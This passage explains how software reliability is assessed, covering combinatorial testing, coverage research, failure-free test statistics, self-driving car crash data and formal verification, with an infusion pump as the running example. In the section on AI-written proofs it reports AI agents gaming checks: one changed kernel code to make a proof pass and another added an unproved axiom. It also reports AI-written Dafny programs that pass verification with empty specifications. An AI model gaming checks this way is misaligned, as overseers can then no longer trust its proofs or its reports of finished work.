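| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (planted faults) | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

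Testing all pairs of factors would have exposed 97% of the medical device failures, but only 62% of those in network security software. No failure needed more than six factors. NIST's *Our Research Program* gives the same maximum for thousands of failure reports. This may be because few decisions in programs depend on many variables. In the aircraft code that Hayhurst and colleagues describe, about 94% of the branching decisions used one or two.

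If no failure in a program needed more than six factors to trigger it, tests of every group of six would find them all, at least when each factor has only a few values. But the six-factor limit is a pattern in past failures, and the next program may not follow it. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo say that testers can never know in advance how many factors are needed to trigger every fault in a system. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, last updated in 2024, calls such testing "effectively exhaustive" but adds that it is not guaranteed to find every defect.

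The records are also incomplete. The medical figures come from 15 years of recalls reported to the FDA, and only 109 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices had enough detail to count the factors. Failures that need many factors are harder to encounter and diagnose, so they may be under-represented. The 2010 guide suggests that as programmers fix the simple faults, those that remain may need more factors.

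Each of the pump's readings has 65,536 possible values, so covering every pair would take at least 4.3 billion tests. If testers reduced each reading to perhaps ten classes, 100 tests might come close to covering all pairs of classes. But combination testing would then depend, like any other division into classes, on the assumption that the software treats all values in a class alike, and it could again miss a fault at 327.67 millilitres an hour. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also warn that the method may work less well for real-time software, such as the pump's controller, where failures can depend on the order of events.

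### Whether coverage predicts fault finding

A coverage figure would be useful evidence about a program if high coverage made tests good at finding faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) examined whether it does in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, using five open-source Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. They randomly drew 31,000 sets of 3 to 3,000 tests from those the developers had written. To measure how well each set found faults, they used *mutants*, copies of the program with one small change, such as a reversed condition. A set "kills" a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it.

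Sets with higher coverage killed more mutants. The rank correlation was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means no relation. But larger sets tend to have higher coverage and also kill more mutants. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only sets of the same size, the correlation always fell, typically to a low or moderate level. For one program, Joda Time, it dropped from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For another, Apache POI, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the sets. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted the results no better than statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes advised developers to use coverage to find under-tested code, not as a target.

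Rahul Gopinath and others presented a rival study at the same conference, *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014). They compared the test sets of many projects instead of many test sets for one program. Statement coverage predicted the number of mutants killed better than the other kinds of coverage they tried, and adding the size of the test set did not improve the prediction.

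Gopinath and Holmes later worked together on a reply to both studies, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that holding size fixed gives misleading results. Size and coverage rise together, so fixing size removes much of the variation in coverage and necessarily weakens its correlation with fault finding. Fixing size also doesn't match practice, because developers don't decide to write 30 tests and then pick them at random.

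They tried a more realistic comparison on 231 real faults from open-source Java programs. For each fault, they built a test set from the developers' own tests, adding a test only if it raised coverage, and repeated this 100 times. On average, these sets were more likely to detect the fault than random sets of the same size. This is better evidence that coverage helps testers choose their next test, because it uses real faults and a plausible way of choosing.

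A high score is still weak evidence that few faults remain. Chen and colleagues also took test sets that detected a fault and cut them down to smaller sets with the same coverage, which were substantially less likely to detect it. When they instead cut the sets down to smaller ones that killed the same mutants, most still detected the fault.

This evidence does not settle whether MC/DC is worth its cost in aviation. Jackson calls it extremely expensive and says that studies have yet to confirm its benefits. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that the requirement may raise costs without necessarily improving quality. But they measured a similar criterion, not MC/DC, and even the developers' complete test sets reached at most 70% on it, while level A software must reach 100%. Their results therefore provide little evidence about coverage above 70%.

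SQLite is an example of full coverage over many years. According to its developers' own account, updated in April 2026, its tests achieve 100% branch coverage and 100% MC/DC for the core of the library, and the project has 590 times as much test code as program code. Even so, *fuzzers* (programs that generate huge numbers of unusual inputs) found many problems after a much improved one appeared in 2014. Most were internal checks that failed in obscure circumstances, but some were crashes and a few were wrong results. The developers now spend most of their testing time on fuzzing.

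They still maintain full coverage because it lets them change one part of the code and be confident that they have not broken another. They think the effort is probably not worthwhile for a typical application, but is justified for a library that so many other programs rely on.

Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. If a report shows that no test has run the pump's code for a nearly empty bag, the makers know they have no test evidence about that code. In aviation, such a gap can also reveal a function that nobody asked for, because tests based on the requirements would not reach it. Even if every line has run, the makers still don't know how often the pump will overdose a patient. To estimate that, they need tests that reflect how often each situation occurs in real use.

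## What failure-free testing says about the failure rate

A system's *operational profile* is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. For the pump, it would include how many hours the pumps spend on adult and children's wards, which rates the nurses set, and how often a tube blocks or a bag runs out. Testers who draw their cases at random from this profile are sampling real use, so they can estimate how often the pump will fail in hospitals. The best result they can get is no failures.

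### How long a clean run has to be

Suppose each trial of a program has the same probability *p* of failing, and the trials are independent. The probability that all *n* trials pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, the program has a 37% chance of passing 100 trials in a row, but only a 4.9% chance of passing 300. A tester who sees 300 passes can therefore conclude that either *p* is below 1% or an event with less than a 5% chance has occurred.

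Classical statisticians choose a *confidence level* C in advance, often 95%. They then make the test long enough that a program with a failure probability of *p* or more would have a chance of at most 1 − C of passing it. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the test needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure for 95% confidence. Similarly, a system must run for about 3/λ hours without failing to support a failure rate below λ per hour.

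The pump's target is fewer than one harmful overdose per 10 million hours, so its makers need 30 million hours of testing without one to support the claim that it meets the target. The number of hours required depends on how much confidence they want.

| Classical confidence | Hours without an overdose | Time with 1,000 pumps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.9 million | 9.5 months |
| 75% | 13.9 million | 1.6 years |
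| 95% | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 99% | 46 million | 5.3 years |

Even a pump ten times safer than the target has a 26% chance of failing the test by giving at least one overdose in 30 million hours. Makers who want to allow for one overdose and still claim 95% confidence need to plan for 47 million hours of testing.

A classical confidence level describes how often the method would pass a pump that misses its target. It is not the probability that this particular pump meets the target, or that it will harm no one next year.

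### The Bayesian version

For that reason Littlewood and Strigini prefer a *Bayesian* calculation, which starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses an observer's beliefs about the unknown failure rate λ. The observer then gives each possible value of λ more or less weight according to how probable it makes the test results. A system with failure rate λ has a probability of e^(−λt₀) of running for t₀ hours without failing, so after a long failure-free run the high rates have almost no weight.

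To represent an observer who knows nothing about the system, Littlewood and Strigini give every value of λ the same weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's distribution for λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours, e^(−λt), over this distribution gives

∫ e^(−λt) t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When *t* equals t₀, the probability is one half. Software that has run for a thousand hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of running another thousand without one. Showing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours would take a billion hours of testing without a failure.

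After 30 million failure-free hours, this observer would give a thousand pumps a 77% chance of going another year without an overdose. The chance would be 99% only for a period of less than 13 days.

The same observer would also give the pump a 95% probability of meeting its target. That equals the classical confidence level for 30 million hours, although the two numbers mean different things. Littlewood and Strigini say the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the observer starts with extremely strong beliefs.

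They admit that their ignorant observer is unrealistic, because nobody thinks a thousand failures an hour is as likely as one. So they also consider an observer with real expectations, who wants even odds that a system will last a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. In one example, before the test begins, the observer already gives the system a 46% chance of lasting that long. A thousand hours without failure raise this to the required 50%, so nearly all the confidence comes from prior evidence about the design.

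### Aircraft and reactors

The pump's target is mild by aviation standards. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil airliners of less than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

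Butler and Finelli worked out how long it would take to test a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is this low, they would have to run the 10,000 copies for about 340 years without a failure. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

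The time needed depends on how often the system receives an input in use. If it receives one a month, and testers can run and check each test in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's test takes 16 days instead of 1.14 million years. At one input a day it takes 1.3 years, and at one an hour almost 32. But a flight control system takes ten or more readings a second, as the pump does, and testers cannot lower that rate to shorten the test. Butler and Finelli also expect slower systems to do more work on each input, so each test would take longer and much of the time saved would be lost.

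For a system that acts only when called on, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, engineers count failures per demand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that requirements have become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, while that of the EPR, a reactor later proposed for Britain, needed 10⁻⁹. Demonstrating these levels with 95% confidence would take 30 million failure-free test demands for Sizewell B and 3 billion for the EPR.

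### Why repairing faults does not shorten the test

When a program fails during testing, most makers find the fault, repair it and carry on testing, and failures usually become less frequent. *Reliability growth models* use the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate how reliable the program has become. This seems to avoid the need for a long run of testing without failures, since the makers can learn from each failure.

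Littlewood and Strigini consider these models accurate in many cases, but only for modest levels of reliability. Their example comes from the testing of a command and control system. After every tenth failure from the 40th on, a model estimated the average time to the next failure. The table gives four of those estimates, in the system's units of running time.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated time to next failure | Test time divided by estimate |
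|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | about 70 |

From the 40th failure to the 130th, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini have consistently seen the same pattern in other data. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the makers repair them first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and repairing each one reduces the failure rate less.

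Littlewood and Strigini cite data on faults in large systems, which Adams published in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* in 1984. About a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A single fault like that in the pump would cause a failure once in 44 million hours, which is within the target even if every failure were an overdose. Five of them together would exceed the target. The makers would have to wait for each of the five to cause a failure, and they could not know when they had found the last.

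Butler and Finelli tried extending a growth model to the reliability levels that aircraft need. They used data from an earlier experiment in which the failure probability of one small program fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 over six rounds of repair. If that trend continued, the makers would have to remove 23 faults before the program was good enough for the ten-hour flight. Finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second. Across the six programs in the experiment, the estimated time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these estimates depend on a trend seen in very unreliable programs continuing down to one failure in hundreds of trillions of inputs.

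A repair can also introduce a new fault. Most growth models treat repairs as perfect or average out the bad ones. Littlewood and Strigini consider this unacceptable for a safety-critical system, because there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do. The only test evidence that a repair is sound is another long run without a failure. If the pump overdoses a patient after 20 million hours and its makers change the code, then under a strict reading of the clean-run formula they must restart the count of failure-free hours at zero.

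### What the formulas take for granted

All these calculations require the tests to match the way people will use the system. Suppose only 1% of the pump's 30 million hours took place on children's wards. Those 300,000 hours support a claim of less than one overdose per 100,000 hours on such wards, which is a hundred times weaker than the target. A children's hospital should rely on the weaker figure. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one setting to another, because nobody could measure how demanding each setting was for the software.

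Someone must also notice every failure. A doctor may blame a patient's sudden decline on the illness and never suspect the pump. If staff recognise only one overdose in ten, 30 million hours without a reported overdose support an upper limit of one overdose per million hours instead of one per 10 million.

The software must stay the same during the test and afterwards, and the trials must be independent. A failure-free run is less informative if failures cluster. For example, if the pump fails only in hot weather, a thousand hours of testing in cool weather provide little evidence about its failure rate, however many readings it takes.

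Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied assessors who are not sure that the trials are independent. They calculated the lowest Bayesian probability of adequate reliability consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. As the failure-free run grew longer, this probability first rose and then fell, eventually to zero. A very long failure-free run can come from a good system or from a bad one in a long spell of easy conditions, and the most sceptical assessor comes to favour the second explanation. The ordinary calculation remained a good guide for longer when the assessor was closer to certain that the trials were independent.

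### What self-driving cars have shown so far

Self-driving cars have now driven far enough for us to try these formulas on real figures. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety relative to human drivers. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries for every 100 million miles driven. The required distances, all calculated at 95% classical confidence, depend on the safety claim being tested.

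| What the miles must establish | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate to within 20%, if it is similar to the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| That a rate 20% below the human one really is lower, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

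A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. At the time, Google's self-driving fleet had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

Google's project later became the robotaxi company Waymo. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March and were adding over 4 million miles a week. The total had reached 271.3 million miles by the end of June, according to Waymo's public safety data.

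This much driving is more than enough to compare injury rates. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95% lower. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

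Besides chance, the comparison is subject to error in Waymo's estimate of the human rate. Companies must report even minor contact involving a self-driving car, but many crashes between human drivers never reach the police. Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. The conclusion does not depend on this adjustment, since the reduction would still be about 74% without it, compared with 82% with it.

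Waymo's cars are also empty some of the time, which leaves fewer people to injure. But crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less common, and Waymo notes that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board. The figures cover only ordinary streets in five urban areas without much snow, so they provide little evidence about safety on motorways or in winter. They also combine mileage from different software versions.

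An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. A second-hand account in Chinese, 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), adds that the data ran from 2021 to 2024 and that the reduction varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the cars had driven little, they crashed slightly more often than human drivers. The same account says the IIHS considered the sample still rather small.

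Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was more sceptical, arguing that crash data for self-driving cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. That is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but only a very large error would turn a 68% reduction into no reduction at all.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not report a separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small to give a statistically significant result. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed. The requirement would rise to about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two.

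At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would pass 435 million miles about ten months after June 2026. If its cars really had 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, 580 million miles would give it about an 87% chance of showing that they had fewer. Detecting an improvement of only 20% would take the full 11 billion miles, or more than 50 years at that pace. The national rate is only a rough comparison, since it includes motorways and every kind of vehicle.

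The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, assuming that a Waymo car's serious crashes are no more likely to be fatal than a human driver's. Three crashes are too few to check this assumption.

Waymo's record does not refute Kalra and Paddock's argument, which was about what developers could show before release. Waymo collected these miles after it had begun driving without anyone at the wheel, so the miles could not have justified the decision to begin. Waymo says it makes such decisions on other grounds, which it sets out in a separate safety case.

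The RAND calculation has also drawn criticism for its simple assumptions. It requires that the cars and the way people use them stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to an engineers' mailing list, Strigini (2025) agreed that they normally do not, but still found the calculation useful as a best case. If a developer's mileage would not support a claim even if every mile counted in full, it does not support the claim in practice.

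### Moving the test into a simulator

Simulation can shorten these waits. If a simulated pump runs a thousand times faster than a real one, a thousand computers can simulate 30 million hours of use in 30 hours. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that faster and cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. But they argued that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulator and the oracle can be trusted, and that these doubts limit how much confidence the results deserve.

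If the pump's simulator doesn't model air bubbles in the tubes, it will never show an overdose caused by a bubble, whether it runs for 30 million simulated hours or 30 billion. If the makers think there is a 10% chance that the simulator leaves out something dangerous, running it for longer will not reduce that 10%. A clean run should even make them slightly more suspicious, because a simulator that cannot produce an overdose always gives a clean run. To reduce the doubt, they would have to compare the simulator with real pumps on hospital wards, which is slow.

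An oracle that misses overdoses has the same effect. The pump's controller takes about a trillion sets of readings in 30 million simulated hours. A person could check only a tiny fraction of the results, so a program has to judge them, and any mistake in that program applies to the whole run.

Waymo has driven too few miles to study deaths directly, so it has used simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that people cause, but it cannot reveal crashes that only a computer would cause, because all the reconstructed crashes were between human drivers.

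How low a failure probability anyone can claim for software depends on the system, the evidence that testers can collect about it and the money available for testing. A small shutdown program with no operating system, for example, is far easier to test than a national air traffic control network. Littlewood and Strigini called it absurd to apply the same limit to every system. They denied having set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand, although other writers often credit them with one.

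### When the failure record is too coarse

Once a system has failed, the quality of the records matters too. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor in a self-driving car that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. A log may record that the monitor failed but not which mistake it made.

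They used a method called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only defensible beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the monitor meets its design target. Many priors fit such a statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the monitor after accounting for the evidence, so the result should never overstate that confidence.

While the monitor had a clean record, an assessor needed the same number of correct decisions, with or without the missing detail, to reach a 95% Bayesian probability that the monitor was reliable enough. After one failure, the numbers differed greatly. In one example, the monitor made a mistake after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knew which mistake it was needed about 10 trillion more correct decisions to return to 95%, while an assessor who had only the count needed about a thousandth as many.

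That example assumes that the assessor can set a minimum probability for each kind of mistake, because no real monitor is perfect at avoiding either. If the assessor could set a minimum only for the two kinds combined, no number of later correct decisions would restore the lost confidence. A sceptic could have believed from the start that a good monitor almost never makes this particular mistake, and would therefore conclude from seeing it that the monitor is bad. Someone who did not know which mistake had occurred could not draw that conclusion, and so would be more confident in the monitor despite having less information.

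The method's result is conservative only with respect to the evidence that the assessor puts into it. Salako and Muhammad's targets are illustrative, and they did not convert the monitor's mistakes into crashes per mile, so the factor of a thousand may not apply to real cars. Their remedy is for an assessor who does not know what kind of failure occurred to do the calculation for every possibility and use the lowest result. If the pump's log shows only that one motor command was wrong, its makers would do the calculation twice, once for a motor that ran too fast and once for a motor that stopped when it should have run.

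## What mathematical proof adds, and what it leaves open

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, usually with a computer checking the proof. Even 30 million hours of testing the pump would cover only the cases that happen to come up. A proof works from the text of the program, as Dijkstra recommended, and can cover every input.

### Proving a limit on the motor speed

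This version of the earlier motor program avoids dividing by zero and enforces a maximum speed.

```
if pressure > limit or flow == 0:
    speed = 0
else:
    speed = 2 * rate * rate / flow
    if speed > max:
        speed = max
```

Suppose the specification requires the speed to end up between 0 and `max`, where `max` is positive and the readings are never negative. The program has only three paths. If the pressure is too high or the flow is zero, the speed is 0, which is within the range. Otherwise the flow is above zero, so the division has a result, which cannot be negative. If that result is greater than `max`, the program replaces it with `max`; if not, it is already within the range. The specification therefore holds for all 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) combinations of pressure, rate and flow.

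A single test would show that a pump with this program never starts. The program keeps the motor off while the flow is zero, and there is no flow until the motor turns. The proof is still correct, because the specification only limits the speed, and a motor that never runs stays within the limit.

The proof also assumes ordinary arithmetic. Suppose the computer stores the result of each step as a 32-bit integer that cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. At a rate of 32,768, twice the square of the rate is one more than this limit. On a typical computer the result becomes a large negative number, which passes the check against `max` and makes the motor run backwards. A proof tool that models the machine's arithmetic would reject the proof until the programmer limited the rate.

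Proofs about loops need one more idea, because nobody can list every number of times a loop might run. This loop gives a dose in small steps.

```
given = 0
while given + step <= dose_limit:
    push(step)
    given = given + step
```

The proof rests on an *invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every round. Here the invariant is that `given` equals the total dose commanded so far and does not exceed `dose_limit`. Both parts hold at the start, since the program has commanded nothing. If they hold at the start of a round, they hold at the end, because the program begins a round only when another step would not exceed the limit. They therefore hold after any number of rounds. Proving that the loop eventually stops takes a separate argument, which fails if `step` is zero.

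A verified program thus consists of code, a specification and a proof, the three parts listed in *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written proofs. With tools such as Dafny and Verus, the programmer writes conditions like the invariant into the code, and the tool searches for a proof. With Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, a person or an AI system writes the proof steps and the tool checks them.

### A verified kernel and what it cost

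The *kernel* of an operating system has full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can do almost any damage. seL4 is a small kernel of about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. In their paper *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues report a proof that the C code always follows an abstract specification of how the kernel should behave. If the proof's assumptions are true, the kernel never crashes, never writes outside an array and never gets stuck in a call.

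The team designed the kernel to be easier to prove. It runs with interrupts switched off except at a few chosen points, and it leaves decisions about allocating memory to other programs. The proof covered only a single-processor version. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the project, the proof applied to 7,500 lines of the C code and left out the assembly code and the code that starts the machine. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) notes that the project's proofs have since grown to include work on the assembly code.

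Slides by NICTA (2009), the Australian research centre where the team worked, list two person-years for designing the kernel, two weeks for writing the first C version, and 12 person-years for the proof. The tools and theory behind the proof took another 10 person-years. NICTA estimated that verifying a similar kernel again would take six person-years, compared with four to six to build one by traditional engineering. A blog post from the project, *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), puts the total cost at under $400 per line, excluding the one-off investment in tools. A comparable kernel without a proof had cost a third to a half as much.

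Testing had found 16 faults in seL4. Verification found another 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. Almost a third of the faults were in the specification, which was supposed to define correct behaviour. A proof attempt can expose such a fault when the specification contradicts something else the team has to prove, but a requirement that nobody wrote down creates no such contradiction.

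### Testing a verified compiler

A *compiler* translates a program into instructions that a processor can run, and a faulty one can produce wrong instructions from a correct program. Xavier Leroy and others wrote a C compiler, CompCert, with a proof that the instructions it produces behave as the C program should. The work took about six person-years.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, each with only one correct meaning. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong.

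"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 previously unknown faults. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, produced a program that treated 1 as greater than 255.

CompCert also produced wrong code, but the faults were in parts that the proof did not cover. According to a passage from the study quoted in the blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), CompCert had none of the middle-stage faults that turned up in every other compiler. By early 2011, Csmith had tested the development version for about six processor-years without making it produce wrong code.

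This is unusually good evidence for proof, because the same programs were used to test both verified and unverified compilers. It covers only the parts of C that Csmith used, which did not include text strings, fractional numbers or functions that call themselves.

### What every proof assumes

Klein and colleagues say that their proof takes "7,500 lines of C code out of the equation". People still have to examine the specification and the proof's other assumptions.

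The specification must rule out the harm people care about. The loop's proof, for example, would not protect a patient whose bag holds the drug at double strength.

The proof also depends on a model of the machine and its surroundings. In the loop, `given` counts the drug that the program has told the motor to deliver. A worn motor may deliver more, and the proof does not account for the difference. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code were all correct.

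Finally, the tool that checks the proof must be sound, meaning it never accepts an invalid proof. The core of a proof checker is usually a small program that people have used on many other proofs. For the pump, a mistaken specification or an inaccurate model is more likely to cause trouble.

### Proofs written by AI

At the start of 2026, proving software correct still took a lot of effort, which *VeriSoftBench* (2026), published in February, describes as a bottleneck. In *DafnyPro*, Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026) had the AI model Claude Sonnet 3.5 add the conditions that Dafny needs to prove existing programs correct. One of their tools prevented the model from changing the programs to make them easier to prove. With their tools, the model succeeded on 86% of a standard benchmark, 16 percentage points more than without them. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling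 Systems Software Verification* (2026) gave the example of a theorem from the seL4 project that two more advanced models failed to prove, although human experts had proved it in three steps.

Six months later, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify the whole of xv6, a Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines that was not designed with proof in mind. The agents wrote most of the 1.6-million-line proof, and the project took 102 days. Two people can put in at most about seven person-months in that time, compared with 12 person-years for the seL4 proof.

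The xv6 proof also covers more of the machine than the original seL4 proof did. It starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it does not depend on the compiler. It also allows for eight processor cores running at once and for power cuts. One theorem shows that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. Like the pump's speed limit, this theorem would hold for a system that printed nothing, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich suggest running the system to check that it responds.

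The work uncovered 13 faults, 10 of them in the kernel. For example, if someone deleted the directory a process was working in, and then that directory's parent, the process could crash the kernel by referring to the parent. Another fault was in the official mathematical model of the RISC-V processor, which the proof uses to describe the hardware. The model let one core restore an entry in a memory table after another core had deleted it. A proof can expose a mistake in its own assumptions, at least when the mistake prevents the proof from being completed. To look for other mistaken assumptions, Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their model with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, so the proof still relies partly on testing.

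The agents also took shortcuts. When one could not prove that a file-system routine was correct, it changed the kernel's source code to make the proof work. On another attempt, an agent added an *axiom*, a statement that the proof checker accepts without proof. The researchers caught this because an automatic report listed every axiom that the main theorem used. The proof had been impossible because a related routine had a fault.

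The theorem about crashes had a less visible problem. It assumed that the system restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk each time, so it did not cover what a crash might do to stored files. An agent had noted this in a long design document, but the researchers had not read all of it and found out only when they asked whether the work was finished.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much a tool's approval can leave unproved. They used the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny. On one set of simple programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs set no condition on the result, so Dafny had checked only properties such as whether the program would finish. Only 1.9% had a condition that referred to a separately defined specification.

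The low figure is due to the instructions as well as the model, because the example program in the prompt also had no condition on its result. The check also detects only whether a program refers to the specification, so it can reject a program with a meaningful condition written directly into the code and accept one whose specification is empty.

Vempaty and colleagues then tried their own system, which requires every program to refer to a specification. Even so, 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests, depending on the benchmark. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is not negative, the program can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still pass verification.

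AI may let the pump's makers prove in weeks what would once have taken years. They could then prove more properties, and repeat the proofs whenever they changed the code. They would still have to decide which properties protect the patient, and read the final theorem carefully to check whether it covers those properties.

### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is a fixed calculation once its training ends, so in principle people can prove things about it. They might prove that its output stays within certain limits, or that a small change to an image does not change its answer. The requirement that a car's network recognise every pedestrian is much harder to specify, because nobody has an exact definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, wrote that engineers could not yet prove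 the design of such software correct, despite intense research. They pointed to simpler safety systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which may not need machine learning and so can be verified by ordinary methods.

The pump's makers could do the same. If a neural network chose the motor speed, a few lines of ordinary code could then replace any value below 0 with 0 and any value above `max` with `max`. The proof that the speed stays within those limits would not depend on how the network worked or how large it was, but it also would not show that the network chose a sensible speed within them.

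### From proof to probability

A proof shows that a program will never fail in a particular way, provided the proof's assumptions are true. It cannot be used to estimate how often the program will fail if an assumption is false. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that good engineering practice, which aims to avoid and remove faults, does not yield a failure rate. Proof and good practice are both evidence about *fault-freeness*, the property of having no fault that could cause the failure in question.

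*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) uses this idea to explain how aircraft certification works. The current aviation guidance, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical of its four levels. Most of the work is examining requirements, designs and code, which does not measure how often the software fails. Rushby and colleagues argue that the extra work on more critical software makes assessors more confident that it has no relevant faults.

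Let *p*ₙ be the probability that the software is fault-free, and *q* the probability that it fails on any one use if it is not. The probability that it survives *n* independent uses is

*p*ₙ + (1 − *p*ₙ)(1 − *q*)^*n*

The second term shrinks as *n* grows, but the first does not. However long people use the software, its chance of never failing is at least *p*ₙ.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the pump's software cannot cause an overdose, and thinks that otherwise it would cause one per million hours. The average rate is then one overdose per 10 million hours, which is the pump's limit. The table compares this pump with a pump that certainly has a fault and causes overdoses at the same average rate.

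| Hours of use without an overdose | Chance if certainly faulty | Chance if 90% likely to be fault-free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 90.5% | 93.7% |
| 10 million | 36.8% | 90.0% |
| 100 million | 0.005% | 90.0% |

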